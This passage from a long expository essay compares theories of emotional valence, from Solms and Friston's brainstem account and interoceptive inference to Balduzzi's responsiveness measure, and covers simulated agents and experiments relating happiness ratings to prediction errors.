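Physiologically, precision corresponds to how strongly neurons that signal prediction errors respond to their inputs. The extended reticulothalamic activating system (ERTAS), a network that keeps the brain awake, adjusts these responses with chemicals such as serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. Solms and Friston therefore think the same system produces both arousal and feeling.

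| Structure | Its role in the theory |
|---|---|
| Medial hypothalamus and other body-monitoring nuclei, including the parabrachial nuclei | Detect unmet needs and trigger reflexes |
| Midbrain "decision triangle" | Ranks the needs |
| Periaqueductal grey (PAG), in the midbrain | Evaluates the error that remains after each action and helps to select the next one |
| ERTAS | Adjusts precision throughout the forebrain |
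| Ventral tegmental area, one of the sources of dopamine | Drives the animal to search for what it needs |
| Cortex | Stores and updates memories, and delays responses so that the animal can think |

In this scheme, the cortex links a feeling to its object. Hunger, for example, begins in the brainstem, and the cortex connects it with the smell of bread. Solms and Friston think that sights and sounds also become conscious only when brainstem arousal selects them.

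### Children without a cortex

The most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. In 1999, Shewmon and colleagues concluded that four such children, whom they had assessed in near-ideal conditions, were all conscious. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker later joined an online group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages and saved about 1,200 that seemed informative. In 2004, Merker spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

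In Merker's description, which Solms quotes at length, the children smiled and laughed, and they cried, fussed or arched their backs when something upset them. They preferred certain toys, tunes and people. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on their favourite toys. Some had absence seizures, brief lapses of awareness, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "back".

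This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the children are awake but blank. But the evidence is sparse, much of it comes from people who love the children, and Merker chose which messages to keep. Any surviving cortex might also have contributed. In PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview, Solms accepts that a sceptic could call the reactions reflexes and says other kinds of evidence are therefore needed.

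The children's use of switches suggests that they can learn what their actions do. But Solms argues that people can learn unconsciously, so by his own standard learning is weak evidence of feeling, and the children's laughter and crying matter more to his case.

### Lesions, electrodes and drugs

Brainstem damage can abolish consciousness. Moruzzi and Magoun showed this in cats in 1949, and later work confirmed it in people. In the podcast, Solms says that two cubic millimetres of damage in the parabrachial complex is enough to cause a coma. Large cortical injuries, by contrast, usually remove only particular abilities. Patients who lose the insula, the part of the cortex where some theories locate feeling, still report feelings.

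Solms and Friston earlier placed the smallest lesion that causes coma in the PAG, but Solms's 2019 paper places it in or near the parabrachial nuclei. The difference matters because, in the theory, the parabrachial nuclei monitor the body, whereas the PAG evaluates the remaining errors that the animal feels.

Electrical stimulation can also produce feelings. Solms and Friston say that stimulating the PAG causes the most intense emotional experiences known. Solms also cites a patient who suddenly became severely depressed when surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure. Unlike the children, such patients can describe what they feel. But they also have a working cortex, so the stimulation may produce the feeling only after its effects spread there.

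The evidence from drugs has the same problem. Most major psychiatric medicines act on chemicals that come from ERTAS nuclei, but these chemicals reach much of the brain, so a drug could change a person's mood by acting on the cortex.

### Does the brainstem only switch consciousness on?

The neuroscientist Christof Koch says the brainstem nuclei enable consciousness but don't provide its contents. In the podcast, Solms compares this view to saying that a television needs electricity but its programmes don't come from the wall socket. On Koch's view, brainstem damage causes a coma because it removes something consciousness needs, so the lesion studies fit his position as well as they fit Solms's.

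Solms replies that a power supply would have no emotional character of its own. If the brainstem only supplied power, an animal without a cortex should be blankly awake at most, yet such animals are often more emotional than intact ones. He also argues that cortical consciousness depends on the brainstem but not the reverse, and calls this a double dissociation, the standard proof in neuropsychology that two functions are separate. But a double dissociation requires each function to survive the loss of the other. Solms describes dependence in only one direction, which Koch could accept if the animals and children turned out to feel nothing.

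So the reply depends mainly on whether a creature without a cortex can feel. The philosopher Thomas Nagel found Solms's case for starting with affect persuasive. But the case for the brainstem is about where feelings arise, and it could be right even if feelings had nothing to do with precision. None of these lesion, stimulation or drug findings distinguishes rising precision from, say, a simple signal that a need is being met.

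### Where action comes in

The theory first introduces action as a requirement for staying alive. Solms says that a system that resists falling apart needs a Markov blanket, including active states that counteract outside influences. Sweating counts as an active state, so this requirement doesn't involve choice or an action model. But without active states, a system couldn't keep itself within its preferred limits, and the theory would have no homeostasis to build on.

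Action has a second role in the theory, because feeling guides the choice of what to do. A body can do only a few things at once, so the brain has to rank its needs. Solms and Friston say feeling is especially useful to organisms that move around, unlike plants. They count thinking as a virtual form of action, so an animal may use a feeling without moving.

This explains why feeling might have evolved, but a feeling can occur when there is nothing to choose. Someone trapped under rubble and running out of air presumably suffers even if they can't move or think of anything that would help. Solms could say that the feeling still has its usual function but can't fulfill it in this situation. It is less clear what he should say about a system that never had choices.

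Unlike the evolutionary story, the precision equation does not require the system to act. Action affects it only through e. Even if the input arrives regardless of what the system does, e can change, and ω will fall as e grows and rise as e shrinks. The filter that estimates the temperature of a sealed box could run this equation. Solms would deny that the filter feels anything, because it has no needs and never has to choose between them.

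The phrase "expected free energy" is ambiguous in the same way. In their equations, Solms and Friston use it for the average of F, which equals −½ ln ω up to a constant. When the lizard's precision drops from 1 to 0.25, this average rises by 0.69, whether or not the lizard has any plans. But Solms later defines expected free energy as uncertainty about the consequences of a possible action, which is much closer to G and so requires policies.

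The 2026 paper by Solms and colleagues doesn't settle whether feeling requires action. In one passage, they write that an agent should feel good when it can take an action that it infers will bring it closer to its preferred state. In another, they write that feeling may arise when something merely pushes the agent away from that state and it has to infer its condition under uncertainty. They don't mention choice in the second passage, although their agent does make choices.

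### A simulated animal with two needs

Timmer (2024), in a Delft University of Technology master's thesis titled *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, used the precision equation in a simulated water animal called Hydar. Hydar can move only up and down. Its preferred temperature is at the surface and its preferred food level is two metres below, so it can never fully satisfy both needs at once.

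In the first experiment, Timmer set the precision of each preference by hand. In the second, Hydar estimated its precisions with Solms's equation while Timmer added noise to one of its external sensors at a time.

| Experiment | Change | What Hydar did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food preference has a tenth of the temperature preference's precision | Moved towards the surface |
| 1 | Food precision rises steadily to ten times that of temperature | Sank below one metre, towards the food |
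| 1 | Both precisions become equal | Settled at one metre |
| 2 | Temperature sensor becomes noisy | Sank towards the food |
| 2 | Noise moves to the food sensor | Rose towards the surface |

Hydar can therefore rank its needs and account for how reliable its information is. But the two experiments use precision in ways that are hard to combine. In the first, rising precision represents growing hunger, although the theory identifies rising precision with pleasure. Timmer had to impose this rise by hand and suggests that a model with more levels might produce it on its own.

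In the second, Hydar gives up on whichever need it can't sense clearly. While the temperature sensor was noisy, the variance of Hydar's internal temperature signal rose to 3.53, compared with 0.10 for food. Timmer interprets this as bad feeling about temperature and good feeling about food. Yet temperature lost influence over what Hydar did, which is odd if bad feeling is supposed to work as an alarm. Timmer says the model is far too simple to be called conscious.

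### The Cape Town agents

Solms's group at the University of Cape Town is developing agents that plan. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the design in *Sophisticated Learning*. Their agent searches a ten-by-ten grid for resources that move with the seasons. It simulates the futures that different actions might lead to, including what it would learn in each and how this would improve its later plans.

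In early trials, the agent survived 8.2% longer on average than a version that didn't simulate its own learning, and 35% longer than agents using Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, another method that plans under uncertainty. The version without simulated learning eventually performed as well as the new agent, but the new agent reached that level 40% faster. These results show that planning what to learn is useful, but they don't establish whether the agent feels anything.

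In the podcast, Solms describes an agent with three needs in a world with four seasons. It can climb a hill to see which season it is in. The group is also building a virtual-reality version for people, who can report their feelings as they deal with similar problems. Solms expects the agents to pass some core tests of feeling within three to five years (2028 to 2030).

The current agent, described in Solms and colleagues' 2026 paper, compares its three needs, considers current and likely future opportunities, and puts one need first. It chooses a policy for that need and adjusts its confidence in the policy as events unfold. It handles the other needs with routine policies, in which its confidence is fixed. This brings the theory closer to affective charge, because the confidence now concerns plans as well as bodily signals.

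The paper proposes to test the agent for hedonic place preference. Zebrafish return to places where they have received cocaine or morphine, although neither drug nourishes them. Researchers on non-human consciousness voted hedonic place preference the most convincing single test in an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu.

The experimenters would give the artificial agent signals that used to mean it was about to meet a need, but without meeting the need. Solms and colleagues predict, but have not yet observed, that the agent would keep returning to the place until its real needs grew strong enough to override the misleading signals.

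They also admit that passing would prove little, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could make the same mistake. They think the mechanism matters more. Because the agent sees its simulated body and world only through limited signals, its beliefs about its needs can differ from the facts, and they regard this as the basis of a subjective point of view. But a robot vacuum cleaner can also be wrong about how much charge it has left. Incomplete information therefore can't be enough, so the argument depends mostly on the competing needs and the way the agent uses its uncertainty.

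On the second of these, the current agent seems to fall short of the original theory. Solms and Friston said that consciousness consists in inferring changes in one's own uncertainty. Solms and colleagues say their agent doesn't represent its uncertainty and only adjusts its confidence in response to new observations. It therefore apparently doesn't make the inference that was supposed to make its uncertainty felt.

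Others doubt that any program could be enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on biology. However, Solms and colleagues quote him as allowing that robots with real needs for energy and repair could have a non-biological form of homeostasis. The Cape Town agent's body is simulated, but Solms plans to put the design into a physical robot.

Solms says in the podcast that his account of feeling is wrong if nobody can build such a system. But this failure would be hard to recognise, because he also accepts that nobody can directly observe whether another system feels.

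## Does valence require a body that must be kept alive?

Solms expects that an agent with a simulated body could feel. Other theorists who also base their accounts of feeling on the body doubt this, because a computer is unharmed when the body it simulates starves. They tie feeling to regulating a real body or to being alive. One of these accounts doesn't attribute a model of anything to the system.

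### Predicting the body in order to control it

A racing heart can be a sign of fear or of having just run upstairs. In 2013 Seth proposed that an emotion depends on what the brain predicts is causing such bodily signals. Sel (2014) writes in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self* that, under this proposal, the brain can reduce its errors about the body by revising the prediction or by changing the body so that the signals fit the prediction better.

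Barrett and Simmons proposed an anatomy for this in 2015. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* (2026) describes their model, in which regions of cortex that control the organs send predictions down to the body and copies of them to the insula. The brain compares the copies with signals from the body and sends back any errors. In this model, a person's feelings combine the brain's predictions about the body with the signals it receives from the body.

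Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, explain how a prediction could change the body. In active inference, the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations that the movement would produce, and reflexes in the spinal cord then make the prediction come true. They think the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, gut and blood vessels, works the same way. Suppose a person's heart is beating 70 times a minute just before a speech, and the brain predicts 90. The mismatch drives the nerves that speed up the heart until its rate reaches 90. The prediction therefore acts as a target, even though it was false when the brain made it. In one of their own examples, blushing, blood vessels widen because the brain predicts the bodily effects of embarrassment.

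Much of the action in this theory is therefore invisible from outside. A person sitting still may be changing their heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar. Low blood sugar can lead to action inside the body or to outward behavior. If the brain gives the bodily errors high precision, reflexes release stored glucose. If it lowers that precision, the person can put up with the low sugar long enough to cook a meal.

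Seth and Friston distinguish predictions used to find out what is there from predictions used to control something. Vision relies heavily on the first kind, since people move their eyes to learn more about a scene. Interoception relies mostly on the second, because it would be dangerous to raise blood pressure too far just to see whether it comes down again.

They also say that an action can reduce error only if the brain can predict how the action would change its signals, which would require an action model. But a reflex can reduce error with only a target and a signal to compare with it, as a thermostat does, so the requirement fits deliberate actions such as cooking a meal better than reflexes such as blushing.

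In 2016 Seth and Friston admitted they had no direct evidence for interoceptive predictions or prediction errors. They argued mainly from the idea that the brain probably treats the body as it treats the outside world. According to *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy*, brain imaging has since confirmed the process that Barrett and Simmons described. Even so, a brain could predict its heartbeat in detail without any of those predictions being pleasant.

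### Which bodily predictions feel good or bad?

Fernandez Velasco and Loev point out that the brain predicts a faster heartbeat both when a person meets a bear and when they meet a lover. The bodily prediction is much the same, but the first meeting feels terrible and the second wonderful. People also predict many bodily changes without feeling anything in particular about them. So a theory of this kind needs to explain which interoceptive predictions belong to feelings at all, and which of those feelings are good.

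One reply is that only predictions that control the body matter. This would distinguish being frightened from merely noticing one's pulse. But it wouldn't explain why fear feels bad, since a command to speed up the heart is neither good nor bad in itself.

A defender could add that the wider context determines whether the feeling is good or bad, because the brain's higher levels have recognised a bear. Fernandez Velasco and Loev think this leads to a regress. The brain has to class the bear as bad before it prepares the body for it, so the preparation can't be what makes the bear bad. Higher-level expectations also shape vision and hearing, so they don't distinguish feelings from other kinds of perception.

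Another possibility is that feelings are better when the brain predicts less bodily change. The best experience would then involve no predicted change, yet joy often comes with a pounding heart and a rush of warmth. *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making* states the more common view that the brain receives coarse signals from the organs, which people experience as pleasant or unpleasant, but this does not explain why the signals feel that way.

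However, regulation can go well or badly, and that would make feelings positive or negative. Seth and Friston discuss a proposal that when people fail for a long time to keep their body in balance, they come to believe that they can't regulate it, which causes first fatigue and then depression. This resembles the loss of confidence that Hesp and colleagues call negative affective charge, except that the confidence concerns the body. Fernandez Velasco and Loev think accounts of this type are plausible for such conditions but describe ordinary feelings poorly.

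The most promising reply borrows from the rate theories. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* cites computational work in which valence corresponds to the rate of change of interoceptive free energy, so a feeling is good when errors about the body are falling. This supplies the missing distinction between good and bad feelings. It also avoids attributing valence to the software that worried critics of Joffily and Coricelli, because a program that sorts photographs has no body to make errors about. Fernandez Velasco and Loev say that a similar version of the bodily theory, in which valence is an expected rate, would fit their own view well.

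Fernandez Velasco and Loev would still object to limiting valence to the body. People enjoy sunsets, Chopin and videos of someone neatly peeling wood, and they find footage of water flowing upwards vaguely wrong. A defender of the bodily view can answer that music changes the listener's breathing and heartbeat, or that culture has taught the listener to expect such changes. Fernandez Velasco and Loev doubt that this covers every case, and the enjoyment of wood-peeling videos does seem hard to explain this way.

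### From regulating a body to being alive

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses interoceptive inference to argue that consciousness of any kind probably depends on being alive. He begins by comparing visual experiences with emotions. Visual experiences have a spatial layout and contain objects, which suits predictions about the outside world, while emotions vary mainly in how good or bad they feel, which suits predictions that help regulate the body. The match is suggestive, but any theory in which feelings guide an animal towards what it needs could also account for it.

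He then argues that regulation extends down to individual cells. Each neuron has to keep itself intact, and some of its apparently random firing may prevent damaging chemicals from building up, so its signalling can't be cleanly separated from its upkeep. Living things are also autopoietic, meaning that they continually rebuild their own parts and boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars.

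Seth connects this upkeep to prediction through the free energy principle. A living cell keeps its states within a narrow range, and according to the principle it does this by minimising free energy, as a brain does when it perceives. He suggests that minimising free energy in metabolism and in perception may physically be the same thing, but notes that researchers still dispute what this means.

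If feeling arises from keeping a body alive, a computer that copies only the brain's predictions leaves out the source of feeling. Seth points out that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". He also says that a simulated brain would be guaranteed to have experiences only if computation is enough for experience. The weather comparison therefore illustrates his position, but someone who thinks that computation is enough will deny that feelings are like rain.

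Seth separates the claim that understanding human feelings requires understanding how human bodies stay alive from the claim that machines cannot feel. He says the first is easier to defend, and it could be true even if a machine could feel. He calls his overall case "not watertight". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

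Seth says a robot with real needs for energy and repair would have a form of homeostasis but still not be autopoietic. Brain organoids, which are lab-grown clumps of human neural tissue, by contrast consist of living cells but typically have no body to regulate and no surroundings to act in. Seth thinks embodiment is very important and perhaps necessary for consciousness, but he finds it conceivable that consciousness is biological and doesn't need a body. If an organoid did feel something, then feeling would not require the regulation of a body, which is where his argument started.

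The argument is also more about whether there is experience than about what makes it pleasant. Someone could accept that only living things have experiences and still agree with Joffily and Coricelli that falling free energy makes those experiences good.

### Moving towards or away from death

Balduzzi agrees that valence needs a system with something at stake, but proposes a measure that "needs no generative model". The measure starts from responsiveness, the sensitivity of a system's actions to its parameters, which in a brain include the strengths of the connections between neurons. The Jacobian, J, is a table of these sensitivities, with a row for each action and a column for each parameter. Its scale, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A system with two actions and two parameters might have the entries 3, 0, 0 and 4, for a scale of 5. If every entry halves, the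 scale falls to 2.5.

The theory uses the logarithm of the scale, λ = ln ‖J‖, so halving the scale always lowers λ by 0.69. When nothing the system does responds any more, the scale is zero and λ is minus infinity. Balduzzi calls the states in which this happens the terminal set, which roughly means death. Valence is the part of the change in λ that comes through the system's internal inputs, u, such as pain receptors, hormones and forecasts of its own energy:

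v = Σ<sub>k</sub> (∂λ/∂u<sub>k</sub>) × (du<sub>k</sub>/dt)

Each product multiplies how strongly a signal affects λ by how fast that signal is changing, and v is the sum of these products. A positive v is a good feeling.

A system can have internal inputs only if it is self-sustaining, which requires at least one essential variable, such as an energy reserve or the condition of its tissue. The system's actions must affect this variable, the variable must affect how responsive the system is, and the variable must be able to drift in a way that moves the system toward the terminal set.

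In the simplest body that Balduzzi simulates, a signal of the energy reserve, E, multiplies all activity by m = E/(E + E<sub>0</sub>), where E<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Valence is then the rate of change of ln m. The totals below use E<sub>0</sub> = 1 for illustration.

| What happens | Reserve | m before | m after | Total valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A meal when nearly empty | 0.5 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.41 |
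| The same meal when full | 4 to 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| A small gain when nearly empty | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.43 | +0.25 |
| An equal loss when nearly empty | 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.51 |

The same meal is about eighteen times as pleasant to the hungry body as to the full one. A loss hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases, because λ can fall towards a lower limit. Both results resemble familiar facts about people, and neither requires anyone to choose a target level of energy. In Solms's theory of needs, by contrast, feeling depends on the distance from a preferred state and on uncertainty about it.

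Balduzzi justifies the restriction to internal signals by comparing kinds of brain damage. A large stroke can destroy much of a person's cortex painlessly, because brain tissue has no pain receptors, while much slighter damage to the nerve pathways from the body can be agonising. The pain therefore can't come from the size of the loss. Balduzzi also cites general anaesthesia, which greatly reduces responsiveness without feeling terrible. This is weaker support, since an anaesthetised patient may have no experience at all.

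Like the other rate theories, this one has trouble with constant pain, because it implies that a body in a steady state has a valence of about zero, however close to death it is. Balduzzi replies that strong, lasting pain is not steady, because the nervous system keeps becoming more sensitive to it. An unfelt change may move λ in the opposite direction at the same time, so that the body's overall responsiveness does not change. Balduzzi accepts that pain that persists while its signals stay constant would count against the theory.

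### Blocking the signal, and chasing it

To separate need from feeling, Balduzzi let the energy reserve affect a simulated body both through a signal, which the theory counts as felt, and by slowing activity directly, which the theory counts as unfelt. A small neural network produced the body's activity, which refilled the reserve. Balduzzi then stopped the activity from refilling the reserve, so the energy ran down.

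Valence was negative while the signal worked, and it became more negative as the reserve emptied. When the signal was frozen at its last value, the reserve fell exactly as before but valence stayed at zero. In a third condition, Balduzzi left the activity connected and forced the signal down to half the true reserve. Valence fell at once and recovered when the forcing stopped. The false signal also made the body forage less, so the reserve itself then fell somewhat.

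The next table gives the sizes of these effects for made-up reserves, with both constants set to 1. It leaves out the reduced foraging in the last row.

| Condition | Reserve | Change in λ through the signal (felt) | Direct change in λ (unfelt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal working | 4 to 1 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Signal blocked | 4 to 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Signal forced to half | stays at 4 | −0.18 | 0 |

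The simulation's result has parallels in humans. Some people who have had diabetes for many years stop noticing that their blood sugar is low, and hormones that signal an empty stomach can make people hungry when they have plenty of energy. The simulation itself is not evidence because, as Balduzzi says, its result follows from the definitions and from choices made by hand. The medical cases are evidence, but they fit any theory in which people feel the body's signals instead of its actual condition, including interoceptive inference.

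This theory can include prediction as one more signal. In another experiment, a cue warned the body of an energy drain five steps ahead. When the cue was false, valence dropped at the cue and turned positive when the cue ended, although the energy reserve barely changed, which looks like dread followed by relief. The theory also predicts that the same mistaken forecast feels worse to a body with less energy left, whereas a theory based only on the size of the error would predict no difference.

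In the second simulation, a body learns how to respond to injury. Its pain receptors can raise or lower activity at the injured place and elsewhere in the body. Balduzzi first trained it to preserve its energy and tissue, and it learned to guard the injured part and to rest as a whole. The injury hurt because resting lowers responsiveness, and it hurt more when the repair took more energy.

Balduzzi then trained the same body to maximise λ itself, including the part that the pain receptors control. It learned to become more active everywhere whenever it was injured. Since valence is change in λ, injury at first produced positive valence. But the activity strained the injured tissue, and repairs used up energy. Foraging also stopped yielding energy, because Balduzzi had set its yield in proportion to y − ½y², where y is average activity. This yield peaks at an activity of 1, falls to zero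 at 2 and is negative above that. The energy reserve collapsed, and total valence ended far below that of the body that had learned to rest.

Balduzzi calls this body a wirehead, after the idea of wiring a brain's reward circuits to a switch. The result is a problem for anyone hoping to produce pleasure by raising the quantity that the theory identifies with pleasure. But the collapse depends on the energy budget Balduzzi wrote into the model, and a body with a larger energy supply could have lasted longer.

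The result also raises a doubt about the theory. If a general rise in responsiveness feels good, panic should feel good too, since a panicking person seems to react to everything. Balduzzi answers that responsiveness depends on how broad a range of things a person responds to, not on arousal, and that arousal narrows attention to a few things. For this answer to work, panic would have to reduce a person's overall responsiveness, and nobody has measured panic in these terms.

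### Language models, robots and simulated bodies

The definition of a self-sustaining system rules out language models, which have no influence over their power supply. Someone could corrupt a model's weights, but this vulnerability doesn't help it qualify, because the model neither avoids the damage nor repairs it. An AI agent that earned money and paid for its own electricity would come closer, since its actions would affect its supply. It probably still wouldn't qualify, because it would run at full speed until someone cut off its power.

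The self-charging robot fails for the same reason. While its battery drains from 100% to 1%, λ stays flat and valence is zero. Then λ drops to minus infinity in one step. If the robot's responsiveness fell in proportion to its charge, λ would fall by 0.69 as the battery went from full to half-full.

Such a robot could qualify, but only if it were also a single subject of experience. In *Differential Functionalism*, Balduzzi (2026) proposes that a system is one subject only if its parts interact, and suspects that ordinary computers largely fail this test. A number in a computer's memory affects nothing until the processor reads it. Chips also split a large calculation into thousands of small blocks that they process separately. The blocks all interact over a long enough period but not over a short one, so any experience in such a machine might come and go. Balduzzi presents this as conjecture.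 If it is right, two robots with the same battery and the same behaviour could differ in whether they feel anything.

Under the theory, Balduzzi's simulated bodies don't have feelings either, because it applies to real self-sustaining bodies and not to simulations of them. The equations describe such a body, but the computer that solves them runs on an outside power supply. By the same reasoning, the agents that Solms's group is developing in Cape Town would feel nothing while their bodies are simulated.

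Seth would probably agree about the simulations, but because he doubts that computation is enough for experience, whereas Balduzzi asks whether the physical machine keeps itself going. They would disagree about a robot with the right kind of battery and hardware. Balduzzi would allow it valence, but Seth's argument suggests that it would also need to be alive in some sense, perhaps by continually rebuilding its own parts.

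### Acting without a model of acting

In the simplest of these simulated bodies, a network produces foraging behaviour without comparing it with alternatives or predicting its results. In the theory of Hesp and colleagues, such a system has zero valence because affective charge requires at least two plans, but Balduzzi's formula assigns it good and bad feelings. An account of valence can therefore require action without requiring a model of action.

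The theory includes action both in λ, which describes how responsive the system's actions are, and in its definition of a self-sustaining system, which requires those actions to affect something the system depends on. The two spectators at Joffily and Coricelli's slot machine would not meet that requirement, however fast their free energy fell.

Balduzzi also compares two versions of the same body. In one, an experimenter sets the energy gain, m. In the other, the body's reserve sets it, and the body's activity refills the reserve. The gain could rise and fall identically in both, but only the second body would have valence. Balduzzi argues that a set of sensitivities is not for or against anything until the system has a stake in its own survival. He adds that the systems people believe to have feelings are all self-sustaining. They are also all animals with evolved nervous systems, so this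 pattern can't show which feature matters.

The experiment with the blocked signal makes the requirement less clear. To run the reserve down, Balduzzi cut it off from the body's actions. The body could then no longer affect its energy, so on a strict reading the reserve was no longer an essential variable and the body should have felt nothing. But Balduzzi reports that it felt the reserve running out. The likely defence is that "self-sustaining" describes what a system can do, which is why an animal that is asleep, idle or tied up still qualifies. The simulated body could feed itself again if Balduzzi restored the link. But then the theory needs a rule for which possible changes count, since an engineer could wire almost any machine so that its actions affected its power supply.

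## Do people's feelings follow the quantities these theories name?

Simulated rats and drivers can't report how they feel, so testing these theories requires people. Psychologists have often asked volunteers to rate their happiness while things go better or worse than expected. Most of these experiments measure reward prediction error, the reward a person gets minus the reward they expected.

*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains how a reward prediction error differs from an error in perception. A reward prediction error is positive when the outcome is better than predicted and negative when it is worse. The errors in a theory like Joffily and Coricelli's have no such sign. A student who predicts a grade of 70 is equally wrong whether the grade is 90 or 50, but would probably welcome only the 90.

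### Happiness while gambling

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people who made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness didn't change significantly, averaging 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end.

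The ratings followed recent events instead:

Happiness(t) = w<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j≤t</sub> γ<sup>t−j</sup> (w<sub>1</sub>CR<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>EV<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>RPE<sub>j</sub>)

CR is the certain sum when the person chose it. EV is the gamble's average payoff when the person chose the gamble, and RPE is the actual payoff minus EV. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had 8% of the influence of a win just now. On average, the model explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

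All three weights were positive, and w<sub>2</sub> was smaller than w<sub>3</sub>. Suppose w<sub>2</sub> is 4 points of happiness per pound and w<sub>3</sub> is 7. Winning £2 in a gamble that could have paid nothing adds 4 + 7 = 11 points. Winning £2 in a gamble that would otherwise have paid £1 adds only 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, because the person expected more.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, and in 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. When they split the phone players into 92 groups of 200, the three weights were positive in every group, and the weight for expectations was below the weight for prediction errors in all but one. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the original results in a preregistered replication in 2021, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective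 well-being*, an entry in a database of replications.

These results fit some of the theories much better than others. Suppose a player knows that a gamble is equally likely to pay £2 or nothing, and has preferences that assign winning a probability of 0.9.

| Quantity | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, if the player expects the true odds | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Surprise, if the player expects to win with probability 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
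| Utility minus expected utility | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Affective charge, if the player knows the odds | Same as after a loss | Same as after a win |

If the player's predictions are accurate, winning and losing are equally surprising, so surprise alone can't explain why winning feels better. Joffily and Coricelli could reply that the player expects to do well at a higher level of the model, as in the second row. The definition Pattisapu and colleagues use (third row) gives valence the right sign for both outcomes without this assumption.

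Affective charge is harder to reconcile with these ratings. It changes when evidence favours one plan over another, but with known odds, a win and a loss are equally likely results of gambling, so neither is new evidence about whether gambling was a good plan. The theory could still account for the ratings if people treat a win as a sign of luck or skill even when they know the odds. They may do so, but Rutledge and colleagues' model explains the ratings without this assumption.

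The positive weight for certain sums also seems to conflict with the third row. Getting a sum that someone already expects involves no reward prediction error, yet these sums raised players' happiness. One answer is that the offer itself produced an error, because a player who sees a generous offer learns that this trial will be better than average. Rutledge and colleagues do say that their three quantities are closely related to the errors that dopamine neurons are thought to signal, which include changes in what an animal expects to get later.

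Expectations also affect happiness even when people don't see the outcome. One laboratory group saw the results of only half their gambles, and for the rest were told only that the outcome had been added to their total. A higher expected payoff still made them happier. This fits Fernandez Velasco and Loev's idea that a feeling is a forecast, although they mean a forecast of how fast errors will fall, and here the forecast was about money.

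In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, correlated with how happy people later said they were. But a test found no significant evidence that events affected happiness through this activity. While people were deciding on their rating, happiness correlated with activity in the right anterior insula, a region that also helps people sense their bodies. This gives some support to bodily theories of emotion, but it doesn't show that bodily signals made anyone happy.

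### Learning which car will win

Players in Rutledge and colleagues' task already knew the odds. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave 75 people a task in which they had to learn the odds. On each trial, participants chose between two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, and these amounts were random. Participants had to work out from earlier races which car was more likely to win.

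In the stable version, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In the volatile version, the better car switched every 20 trials. People did 80 trials of each and rated their happiness every three or four trials.

The points on offer influenced people's choices but had little effect on how they felt. Happiness followed the probability prediction error, which is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the estimated chance of winning. If someone thinks their car has a 60% chance of winning and it wins, this error is 0.4, whether the win is worth 5 points or 50. A model based on this error explained 50% of the variation in happiness in the stable task, compared with 38% for a model based on reward prediction error.

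Affective charge matches people's feelings better here than in the gambling task. A win is evidence that the person has picked the faster car, so it should raise their confidence in the plan to choose that car again. The number of points does not indicate which car is faster.

But the size of the effect doesn't fit. People learned about three times as fast in the volatile task, with a learning rate of 0.47 compared with 0.16. After an unexpected win with an error of 0.4, they would raise their estimate of the car's chances by 0.19 in the volatile task and only 0.06 in the stable one. If pleasure were the change in what people believe about their options, the win should feel much better in the volatile task, but the error's weight on happiness was slightly lower there, at 1.14 compared with 1.32. This doesn't refute the affective charge theory, because affective charge also depends on how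 much better one plan is than the other, but the theory's defenders have to explain why faster learning didn't bring stronger feelings.

Blain and Rutledge also fitted an even simpler model, which uses only recent wins and losses and no expectations, and it did nearly as well. It explained 57% of the variation in the stable task and 63% in the volatile one. Their preferred model, which includes both the estimated chance of winning and the error, explained 58% and 62%. Statistical comparisons favoured the preferred model in the stable task but favoured neither in the volatile one. Much of the result could therefore be explained by people liking winning and disliking losing.

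### Hours after an exam

Money and points in a laboratory are small stakes. Villano and colleagues (2020) studied 249 psychology students who predicted their grades shortly after midterm exams. Once the students saw their actual grades, they answered a survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours.

Villano and colleagues used 93 of the students to develop a model and the other 156 to test it. In the test group, the gap between the real and predicted grade had a coefficient of 3.10 for positive feelings, while the grade itself had a coefficient of 0.21, which was not significant. For negative feelings, the coefficients were −2.69 for the gap and −0.69 for the grade, both significant. The effect of an unexpected grade took 6 to 6.5 hours to fall by half for positive feelings and 8 to 8.5 hours for negative ones. The University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation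 in the real world* (2020) quotes one of the team as surprised by how much longer the negative feelings lasted.

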